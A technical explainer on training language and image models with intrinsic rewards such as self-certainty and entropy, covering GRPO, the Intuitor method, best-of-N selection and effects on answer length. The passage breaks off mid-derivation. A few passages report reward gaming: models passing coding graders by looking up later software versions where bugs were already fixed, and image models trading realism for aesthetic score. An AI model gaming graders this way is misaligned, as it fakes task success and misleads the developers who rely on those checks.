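# Self-Certainty and Other Intrinsic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning of Text and Image Models, and Their Effect on Reasoning Length

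## Where the reward comes from when a generative model is trained

Reinforcement learning trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, in a loop. The model produces several outputs, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Most rewards come from outside the model, for example from people who compared answers, an answer key, or a suite of software tests. An intrinsic reward comes from the model itself. The program computes it from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or from the agreement among several of its answers to one question, so nobody needs to know which answer is right. Since 2025 several research groups have trained language models on intrinsic rewards alone, and others have tried the same with image generators.

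### A model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This is sampling, and it is why one prompt can yield many different answers. A whole answer $o$ to a prompt $q$ has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

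$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, a rule that gives probabilities to actions. In the classical setting, an agent acts, sees the world change and acts again. Language-model training keeps little of this, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt is the situation, the entire answer is the single action, and one reward arrives for all its tokens together. Some image generators can be treated the same way. Janus-Pro, the model that Chen, Ban and colleagues (2025) train in *IRIS*, represents a picture as a sequence of image tokens. In their set-up, it first writes a description of the picture and then produces the image tokens, so a single answer contains both text and image tokens.

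Training looks for weights that raise the expected reward. The obstacle is that nobody can differentiate an answer key with respect to a model's weights. The policy gradient gets round this with a line of calculus. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_o r(q,o)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(q,o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,\big]$$

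The program therefore only has to sample answers, score them, and push up the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, add the usual refinement of subtracting a baseline from the reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes its estimates less noisy. The difference between reward and baseline is called the advantage. If a model attempts a sum four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. With the mean as baseline, the right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so the update makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

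The derivation assumes that the reward for a given answer stays fixed while the weights change. This holds when the reward comes from an answer key, but not when it is computed from the model's own probabilities, since the same answer would then score differently after every update. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, nevertheless keep the training algorithm unchanged and replace the verified reward with self-certainty, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from a uniform guess.

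Pushing an imperfect reward as high as it will go tends to produce answers that score well and are bad. The standard precaution is a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the training, together with a penalty on departures from it:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(q,o)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the current model. It is zero when the current and reference models agree and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence. Zhao and colleagues use 0.005 in their mathematics runs and 0.01 for code, and Chen and colleagues use 0.01 for images. Lambert notes that many projects which train on verified answers now switch the penalty off. That is easier to defend with verified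 answers than with an intrinsic reward, where the reference model is the only part of the objective that does not change during training.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Results with intrinsic rewards depend heavily on the model that training starts from. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, mostly from the web. Lambert gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, replies with the name and the dates of his two terms. Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests with good responses, about a million of them for Tülu 3. Its developers then trained it on about a million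 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the final answer, in which they set out intermediate steps, try approaches and sometimes backtrack. Developers train this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the gains can be large. Liu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 39.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning, at 71.0%. A cheaper method is distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes a model, usually a smaller one, on chains of thought written by a stronger model. A distilled reasoning model already writes long chains of thought before any reinforcement learning of its own begins.

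These differences affect every before-and-after comparison. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest base model Zhao and colleagues tested, solved 0.2% of a set of grade-school word problems when they put the questions in chat form. It tended to repeat itself, and any training that gets such a model to answer in an orderly way will look like a large improvement in arithmetic.

### External rewards and what they cost

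The oldest external reward for language models is human preference. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer reduces their rankings to pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, without recording how much better the chosen one was. A second network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to score any text with a single number. InstructGPT, whose method later developers copied, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an outside estimate that the preference data for Llama 2 cost around 8 million dollars. Many developers now use another language model to compare the answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent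 but more biased. For instance, language models tend to favour their own responses.

Verified rewards need no raters. In mathematics, the simplest reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one character for character and 0 otherwise; in programming, the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests. Each check costs almost nothing, but building the tasks is expensive. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at start-ups and laboratories in this field. Most tasks cost between 200 and 2,000 dollars, though a complex software engineering task could cost 20,000, and contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter. Tasks must also be the right difficulty, because if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing. Buyers therefore ask for a success rate of at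 least 2 or 3 percent. The graders also need repeated fixes, because models find ways to pass without doing the work, such as looking up later versions of the software in which someone has already fixed the bug.

Some tasks have no clean check. Several programs may pass the same tests while one of them is much better designed, as a researcher told Barber and Denain. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) predicts that reliable answers to train on will become harder and harder to obtain once models match or surpass human experts in a field. This is the strategic case for intrinsic rewards, but researchers have tested these rewards mostly on mathematics, where, according to Barber and Denain, checkable tasks are comparatively easy to make. The fields that most lack a check are also the ones where it is hardest to tell whether an intrinsic reward worked.

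Generated images can't be checked against an answer key, so other models score them during training. Chen and colleagues use four such scorers for comparison. HPSv2 predicts which image people would find more attractive. GroundingDINO, an object detector, checks whether the requested objects are present in the right number and arrangement. GIT answers questions about colours and textures, and a fine-tuned multimodal model rates the overall match between image and prompt. Each scorer measures little beyond its own criterion. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on HPSv2 alone, its aesthetic score on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while its realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that training this model improves the measures closest to the reward and degrades others,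 and that none of the rewards compared did much to reduce visible artifacts.

### The bet on confidence

In this literature, a model is confident about the next token when its probability distribution puts nearly all the probability on a few candidates, and unsure when the probability is spread over many, which means the distribution has high entropy. Intrinsic rewards rest on the assumption that a model is on average more confident when it is right.

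Zhao and colleagues support using self-certainty as a reward by citing earlier work, which found that language models are less confident on difficult or unfamiliar problems and that self-certainty helps to pick the better answers from several candidates for the same question. The second finding is the one that matters for training, because the update compares answers to the same prompt. If a model were sure of itself on easy sums and unsure on olympiad problems, but equally sure of its right and wrong attempts at any given problem, its confidence would track difficulty but would not help it learn to favor correct answers.

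In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded confidence during training and found that both confidence and accuracy rose. Confidence had to rise if the training worked, so the rise in accuracy is the informative result. They also found that the link between the two was strongest in the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer, and weak near the beginning. If a model is confidently wrong, training will still reinforce the error as strongly as it would a correct answer. For images, Chen and colleagues instead reward uncertainty, on the grounds that their model's most confident images are plain and uniform.

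The idea is older than language models. In semi-supervised learning, only a few training examples have labels. In 2004, Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed using the unlabelled ones by penalising a classifier for high entropy in its predictions on them. He et al. trace the reasoning to low-density separation, the principle that the boundary between two classes should run where examples are scarce. A classifier that is unsure about many examples has probably drawn its boundary where examples are dense. A related method treats the classifier's most confident predictions as labels. Both methods still use some genuine labels, which constrain the classifier.

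Test-time adaptation does not need labels. Tent, a 2020 method, adjusts a trained classifier on unlabelled data of a kind it did not meet in training, to lower the entropy of its predictions. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe Tent as the work closest to their own and adopt much of its set-up. Except on one benchmark that has a standard training set, they train on the test questions without the answers.

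The term "intrinsic reward" comes from another branch of reinforcement learning, where it usually meant nearly the opposite of a reward for certainty. Researchers who wanted an agent to explore a game or simulated world without an outside score rewarded it for novelty, such as reaching situations it could not yet predict. Some methods rewarded high entropy directly. Prabhudesai and colleagues note the reversal and report that lowering entropy helps language models. A likely reason is that a pretrained language model can already produce many correct solutions and mostly needs to produce them more often, whereas an agent with random weights must find them from scratch.

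### Confidence within an answer, agreement across answers

He and colleagues sort intrinsic rewards into two families. Certainty-based rewards measure how peaked the model's predictions were as it wrote a single answer. Ensemble-based rewards compare several answers to the same prompt and favour the ones that agree. The simplest version treats the most common final answer as if it were correct, which assumes that independent attempts will agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong.

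A reward based on voting needs a rule for deciding whether two answers agree, which is easy for a number at the end of a mathematics problem and hard for an essay. A certainty score can be computed for any sequence of tokens, which Prabhudesai and colleagues consider its main advantage over voting. But a certainty score can rise because of the wording alone, whereas a vote depends on the answers themselves.

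A reward can be external even when it uses no labels. One method that He and colleagues discuss rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token in ordinary unlabelled text. This reward is external because the text, which comes from outside the model, determines whether the prediction is correct.

Researchers disagree about whether an intrinsic reward can replace an external one. Zhao and colleagues report that training with self-certainty matches training with an answer key on mathematics benchmarks. He and colleagues find that intrinsic rewards of both families help at first and then do harm. Researchers also disagree about how these rewards affect the length of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can become more confident in its conclusion by setting out its steps in more detail, and one of their models wrote markedly longer answers as it trained. If confidence rewards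 lengthen reasoning in general, every answer takes more compute to generate, and the extra text may also account for part of the gain in accuracy.

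## How a model's confidence in its own answer is measured

A confidence score can be calculated from a language model's next-token probabilities with almost no extra computation, because the model already produces them. Scores differ in which probabilities they include and in how they combine per-token values into one value for the whole answer. In the formulas below, $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer $o$.

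### Five scores from the same probabilities

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced self-certainty. At each position it is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the probability $1/|V|$, to the model's distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = \sum_{v} \frac{1}{|V|} \log \frac{1/|V|}{p_t(v)} = -\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \log p_t(v)$$

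This value is zero when the model has no preference among tokens and grows as its distribution moves away from uniform. The self-certainty of an answer is the average of this value over the answer's $T$ positions. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) prints the right-hand side with both signs reversed, which would make the score fall as the model became more certain.

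Token entropy is the more familiar measure:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log|V|$, when all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Prabhudesai and colleagues use negative entropy, averaged over the answer, as their reward.

Self-certainty and entropy both use the whole distribution, whichever token the program then draws from it. The mean log-probability uses only the tokens actually written:

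$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log p_t(o_t) = \frac{1}{T} \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

Perplexity, a standard measure for language models, is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, so the answer with the highest mean log-probability always has the lowest perplexity. He and colleagues list the mean log-probability as "trajectory-level entropy". The name makes sense even though the formula contains no sum over alternatives, because the entropy of the distribution over whole answers is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, and a single sampled answer gives a rough estimate of that average. Similarly, if the program samples from $p_t$ unaltered at each position, the expected value of $\log p_t(o_t)$ is $-H(p_t)$, so the mean log-probability is a noisier version of negative entropy.

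The raw sequence probability is the product $\prod_t p_t(o_t)$. It also depends on the written tokens, and it is the only one of the five scores that is not averaged over length. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a sequence probability of about 3 in 100,000. For 200 such tokens, the sequence probability is below 1 in a billion, although the mean log-probability is −0.105 in both cases. Ranking answers by raw probability therefore heavily favours short ones.

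The last score is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, $p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$. A version by He and colleagues uses only the tokens of the final answer, while Jin and colleagues average the gap over the entire response. Like self-certainty and entropy, the gap at each position does not depend on which token the program draws there. An unlikely draw can still change the scores at later positions, because the model predicts every later token from text that includes it.

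### Why self-certainty and entropy can disagree

He and colleagues call minimizing entropy "functionally similar" to maximizing the divergence from a uniform distribution. That is exactly right for one of the two possible divergences. KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the reverse form, which averages over the model's distribution instead of the uniform one, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, U) = \log|V| - H(p_t)$$

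Since $\log|V|$ is a constant, lowering the entropy and raising the reverse divergence are the same thing. Self-certainty is the forward form, and it can put two distributions in the opposite order. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and two distributions, A = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) and B = (0.50, 0.49, 0.005, 0.005). With natural logarithms, the scores at this one position are:

| Score | Averaged over length | Depends on written token | A | B |
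|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Yes | No | 1.324 | 1.614 |
| Entropy (low means confident) | Yes | No | 0.698 | 0.749 |
| Gap between top two | Yes | No | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability, likeliest token written | Yes | Yes | −0.357 | −0.693 |
| Log-probability, second token written | Yes | Yes | −1.273 | −0.713 |
| Raw probability, likeliest token written | No | Yes | 0.70 | 0.50 |

B splits most of its probability almost evenly between two tokens. It is less certain than A by entropy but more certain by self-certainty, because it assigns half as much probability as A to the two unlikely tokens. Self-certainty weights each of the four log-probabilities by a quarter, so halving the two small probabilities adds 0.347 to the score, far more than the 0.056 that B loses on its top two tokens. Entropy weights each log-probability by the probability itself, so the unlikely tokens have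 little effect on it.

A real vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens, but only a handful are plausible at any position, so self-certainty depends almost entirely on how little probability the model gives the rest. If the most likely token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.75 while every other probability halves, self-certainty rises by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. It rises by about the same amount if the most likely token goes from 0.99 to 0.995 and the others halve, though the model's samples would barely change. Self-certainty has no upper limit, so it can keep rising this way even as entropy approaches its minimum of zero.

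Prabhudesai and colleagues describe self-certainty as mode-seeking and entropy as mode-covering. These terms normally describe the result of fitting one distribution to another by minimizing a divergence. Here training increases the divergence from uniform, so the terms are of little help in predicting what either reward will do.

In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, a shop sells glasses at 5 dollars, with every second glass at 60% of the price, and the question is what 16 glasses cost. A response that reached the correct answer of 64 dollars had a self-certainty of 17.81. Another, which reduced the price again with each glass and arrived at 12.50 dollars, had a self-certainty of 17.13. If the scores use natural logarithms, the difference of 0.68 means that the geometric mean probability of the vocabulary tokens was about half as high during the correct response.

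The uniform distribution is a convenient reference, but others are possible. Kang and colleagues also tried the token frequencies in the model's own answers to training questions, but kept the uniform distribution. In a single run with 64 candidates per question, using the token frequencies left accuracy on the MATH test set nearly unchanged but lowered it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 88.55% to 86.35%.

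Many later papers use only the $k$ most likely tokens instead of the full vocabulary. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines token confidence as $-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_t^{(j)}$, averages it over an answer and also calls the average self-certainty. This version still weights tokens equally but leaves out nearly all of the low-probability tokens. Findings about it are therefore only indirect evidence about the full-vocabulary version.

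### Choosing among sampled answers

Kang and colleagues designed self-certainty for best-of-N selection, in which a program samples $N$ answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. They sampled 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared selection from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and all 64. They first discarded responses from which they could not extract an answer. They compared the measures on LiveBench-Math, a benchmark newer than the model. Perplexity worked well with few candidates. Accuracy kept improving up to 64 candidates with self-certainty, but levelled off or fell beyond 16 with every other measure.

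More candidates make the test harder, because a larger pool contains more extreme scores. If the highest scores often belong to defective text, a bigger pool makes the selected answer worse.

The next table gives their accuracies in percent on four benchmarks. The larger pool is 32 candidates for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the others. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of short Python programs. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. "First answer" takes the first response that contains an answer, which amounts to picking a valid response at random. Majority voting returns the most common answer.

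| Benchmark | Greedy | First answer | Self-certainty, N = 8 | Self-certainty, larger pool | Majority vote, N = 8 | Majority vote, larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 12.23 | 17.66 | 20.87 | 22.01 | 22.50 | 26.25 |
| GSM8K | 84.00 | 82.08 | 87.32 | 88.90 | 89.42 | 90.99 |
| MATH | 47.96 | 49.09 | 54.63 | 56.70 | 58.60 | 63.40 |
| CRUXEval-O | 39.88 | 42.93 | 45.38 | 45.83 | 47.58 | 50.42 |

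On MATH, choosing among 64 candidate answers by self-certainty scores 7.6 points higher than choosing a valid answer at random, so self-certainty does help identify correct answers. Majority voting on the same candidates gains 14.3 points. Increasing the pool from 8 to 64 candidates adds 4.8 points for majority voting and 2.1 for self-certainty. Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible, as on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks in which nearly every sampled program is different. There, choosing by self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both models tested.

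Kang and colleagues then combined the two methods. They ranked the answers by self-certainty and gave the answer at rank $r$ a vote of $(N-r+1)^p$. At $p = 0$ this is an ordinary vote, and at very large $p$ the top-ranked answer always wins. With $p = 1.2$ and 64 candidates, accuracy on MATH was 64.10%, compared with 63.40% for ordinary voting. They also tried averaging self-certainty over the responses that shared an answer and picking the answer with the highest average, but accuracy was only 46.92% with 8 candidates and 32.94% with 64. This is probably because an answer that occurs only once or twice can have a very high average by luck, and a larger pool contains more such answers.

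### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Selection accuracy depends on both the quality of the score and the rule that uses it. The usual way to test a score by itself is the AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration, which requires, for example, that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration doesn't apply directly to self-certainty, because a value such as 17.81 is not a probability.

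An AUROC can still mislead if it pools answers to different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. All ten answers to the first question score 1, and nine of them are right. All ten answers to the second score 0, and one of them is right. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the score can't help choose among the answers to either question because they all have the same score.

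The distinction weakens one piece of the original evidence. Kang and colleagues plotted self-certainty for thousands of correct and incorrect responses to MATH problems of one difficulty level, and the correct responses had higher self-certainty on average. Some problems within a level are harder than others, so part of that difference may come from the difficulty of the problems rather than the correctness of the responses. This objection doesn't apply to their best-of-N results, because best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same question.

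Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of separation with five recent open models, on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They computed the scores from the 20 most likely tokens. For answers to the same question, the AUROC was 0.615 for self-certainty and 0.532 for negative entropy. When they tested whether models more often correctly answered the questions with higher average confidence, the AUROC was 0.733 for self-certainty and 0.664 for negative entropy. Part of this difference comes from questions that a model always or never solves. When they restricted both tests to questions with some right and some wrong answers, the advantage for self-certainty was no longer statistically clear.

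The averages hide large differences between models. With Qwen3-8B, self-certainty reached 0.672 within questions, while negative entropy was at chance, 0.499. With Gemma 4-E4B, the two were about equal, at 0.655 and 0.666. With GPT-OSS-20B, self-certainty was only 0.529. These results give some support for preferring self-certainty to entropy as a guide to correctness, but the support varies by model, and for some models neither score is much use.

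Some of the variation in confidence is unrelated to correctness. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher average confidence than words. The later pieces of a word also had higher confidence than its first piece, since the beginning usually determines the rest. An answer can therefore score higher because it contains more formulas. Zhou and colleagues found the information about correctness mostly near the end of an answer, which agrees with what Prabhudesai and colleagues observed during training. Even there the information was modest, and the best average AUROC for any segment was 0.633, obtained from the final-answer tokens with a related score.

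Fu and colleagues had reached a similar view of whole-answer averages. They sampled 512 answers per question and weighted each vote by the answer's average confidence. Across three models and four sets of competition problems, this weighting changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. A small effect is expected if the scores resemble 17.81 and 17.13, because the votes then have nearly equal weight. Keeping only the 10% of answers with the most confident final 2,048 tokens had larger effects, both good and bad. On one competition, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 69.6% to 83.9%, and it lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%.

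### Long answers and high scores

Anyone who rewards confidence needs to know whether a model can raise it by writing more. Kang and colleagues plotted each confidence measure against the length in characters of responses to LiveBench-Math. Longer responses had higher confidence by every measure except self-certainty, which stayed roughly level. Repetition is one plausible cause, because repeated text is easy to predict, so an answer stuck in a loop becomes more probable per token as it goes on. Perplexity favoured responses that never reached an answer, while self-certainty scored them low. Kang and colleagues concluded that models could not manipulate self-certainty by adding meaningless reasoning. Zhao and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers from the earlier paper, also cite self-certainty's lower length bias as a reason to use it as a training reward.

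The plot doesn't provide enough evidence for this conclusion. It covers one model on one benchmark and combines easy and hard questions. If hard questions produce longer, less confident answers, they could hide a tendency for longer answers to the same question to score higher. The model also had not been trained to raise its self-certainty, so the plot can't show what it would write after such training.

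Later evidence from a reasoning model suggests that confidence is linked to shorter answers. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and scored them with the top-20 version. On GSM8K, average confidence fell as answers grew longer, with a rank correlation of −0.50. Among correct answers to the harder MATH500 problems, the correlation was near zero (−0.08). Ranking the GSM8K answers from shortest to longest identified correct ones better than average confidence did, with within-problem AUROCs of 0.636 and 0.595 respectively. After Mallappa removed the part of the score explained by length, average confidence was no better than chance at identifying correct answers on either benchmark.

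This result comes from one small model and the short form of the score, so it does not refute the original plot, but it does show that measures in this family are not always independent of length. Whether training on confidence makes answers longer or shorter depends on how the model changes as well as on the formula.

### From choosing answers to training on the score

Best-of-N selection works if the top-scoring answer is right more often than a random one. Training uses every score in the group, so a poor ranking anywhere in it affects the update. The relevant figure for training is therefore the within-question AUROC, which is 0.615. A signal this weak can still be enough for training if its mistakes are random, because they tend to cancel over thousands of updates while the small tendency to favour correct answers remains. Mistakes with a common cause, such as a preference for formulas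 or short answers, accumulate.

Selection can also choose only from answers the model already writes. A defective answer that turns up once in a million samples will almost never be among 64 candidates, but training can make it common if it scores well. Kang and colleagues removed responses without an answer before choosing, whereas Zhao and colleagues apply the reward to every sampled response. Selection results from text models also can't show whether training should reward high or low self-certainty for other kinds of output. The image-generation work on Janus-Pro rewards low self-certainty.

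The scores also change during training. Jin and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after 105 training steps on programming problems and found that training on self-certainty had raised the scores of both correct and incorrect programs. The two groups' scores overlapped more than in a copy of the model trained on test results instead, so self-certainty was a poorer guide to correctness in the model trained on it.

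## How group-relative training uses a confidence score

Training a model on a confidence score requires a rule that turns scores into changes to the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a mathematics model. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict rewards and uses its predictions as a baseline to compare actual rewards against. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

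### One round of GRPO

At the start of a round, the program saves a copy of the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and samples $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ from it for each prompt $q$ in the batch. It scores every answer, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and converts the rewards into advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

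All tokens of answer $i$ share the advantage $\hat{A}_i$, including those that had nothing to do with its score. The program then changes the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big(c_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(c_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

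The expectation is over prompts and the groups of answers sampled for them, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in $o_i$. The ratio

$$c_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

compares the probability of a written token under the model in training with its probability under the saved copy. It starts at 1. Raising it increases the objective if the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so if the advantage is negative.

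The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. Because the objective takes the smaller of the two products, it stops growing once a token with a positive advantage is $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as before. Zhao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so for a token that started at a probability of 0.50, the objective stops growing at 0.60 if the advantage is positive and at 0.40 if it is negative. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the unclipped product is the smaller one, so training can still correct it.

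Clipping matters only when the program makes several updates from the same answers, because every ratio is exactly 1 at the first update. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question and made a single update per round. With a single update, the gradient of the first term is the ordinary policy gradient, with each token weighted by $\hat{A}_i/T_i$.

The last term is the penalty for departing from the reference model:

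$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})} - 1$$

The average of this penalty over tokens sampled from the current model is the KL divergence. GRPO adds the penalty to the objective rather than the reward, so it does not affect which answers in a group score above average. The program replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ every round but usually keeps $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fixed.

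### Intuitor's one change

Intuitor, the method from Zhao and colleagues, sets $r_i$ to the self-certainty of $o_i$ and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. The probabilities for the score come from the model being trained, because using a frozen copy gave worse results.

The main runs start from the base models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B and use the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset without their answers. Each update uses 128 problems with 7 sampled answers each, 896 answers in all. Each run ends after 58 updates, about one pass through the problems. The KL weight $\beta$ is 0.005, the sampling temperature is 0.9 and the maximum answer length is 3,072 tokens. The comparison runs, which train on verified rewards, use the same settings.

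The paper is inconsistent about two of these settings, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the released code. The appendix lists a KL weight of 0.0005, but the main text and the experiment on KL weights both give 0.005. The learning rates in the main text are also ten times those in the appendix.

### Small differences, full-sized updates

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem, with self-certainties of 20.0, 20.2, 20.4 and 21.4. The mean is 20.5 and the standard deviation is 0.54. The table shows the resulting advantages, followed by those for a group whose differences are a hundred times smaller and for two groups scored against an answer key.

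| Reward | Scores of the four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 20.0, 20.2, 20.4, 21.4 | −0.93, −0.56, −0.19, +1.67 |
| Self-certainty, differences a hundredth as large | 20.495, 20.497, 20.499, 20.509 | −0.93, −0.56, −0.19, +1.67 |
| Verified, first answer right | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Verified, all wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first two rows have the same advantages because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. In the second group, the highest and lowest scores are only 0.014 apart, so the geometric mean probability of the vocabulary tokens was 1.4% lower during the most confident answer than during the least confident one. This very small difference in confidence produces an update as large as the first group's. In general, the squared advantages in a group add up to $G$, however close together the scores are.

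These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$. With the sample version, which divides by $G-1$, the top advantage would be 1.45. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to clipping, notes that the choice between them affects the estimate. It also adds the usual small constant to the denominator to prevent division by a near-zero spread. Here, a constant of 0.0001 would only lower the second group's top advantage from 1.67 to 1.64.

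When GRPO rewards correctness, every answer in an all-right or all-wrong group gets zero advantage, which *RePO* (2025) lists as one of GRPO's weaknesses. Self-certainty avoids this because its values almost never tie. But when all four answers are wrong, the model still learns to write the most confident one more often. When all four are right, it learns whatever distinguishes the most confident one, which may be only its wording.

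The case for normalising rewards within a group assumes that the differences between them are meaningful. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) describes the procedure as a way to emphasise differences between answers to one prompt, so that the training signal stays reliable even when rewards are sparse. This is reasonable if the rare reward marks a correct solution, but if the score is only weakly related to correctness, normalising amplifies noise as readily as information.

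Zhao and colleagues' other experiments are consistent with this. When they doubled the group size from 7 to 14 for the 3B model, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.4% on GSM8K and from 61.2% to 64.4% on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems. They attribute the gain to less noisy advantages, but it comes from one pair of runs, and sampling error alone is about 2 points for a MATH500 score in this range. They also found that the method is sensitive to the learning rate. On Qwen2.5-7B, a rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ brought a short improvement followed by a decline, while $1 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable. When the advantages don't shrink as the evidence gets weaker, keeping updates small depends more on the learning rate.

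### Why the score enters as a fixed number

Unlike an answer key, self-certainty is a smooth function of the model's weights, so a program could differentiate it and raise it directly. Write $u_\theta(o)$ for the self-certainty of answer $o$. The full gradient of its expected value has two parts:

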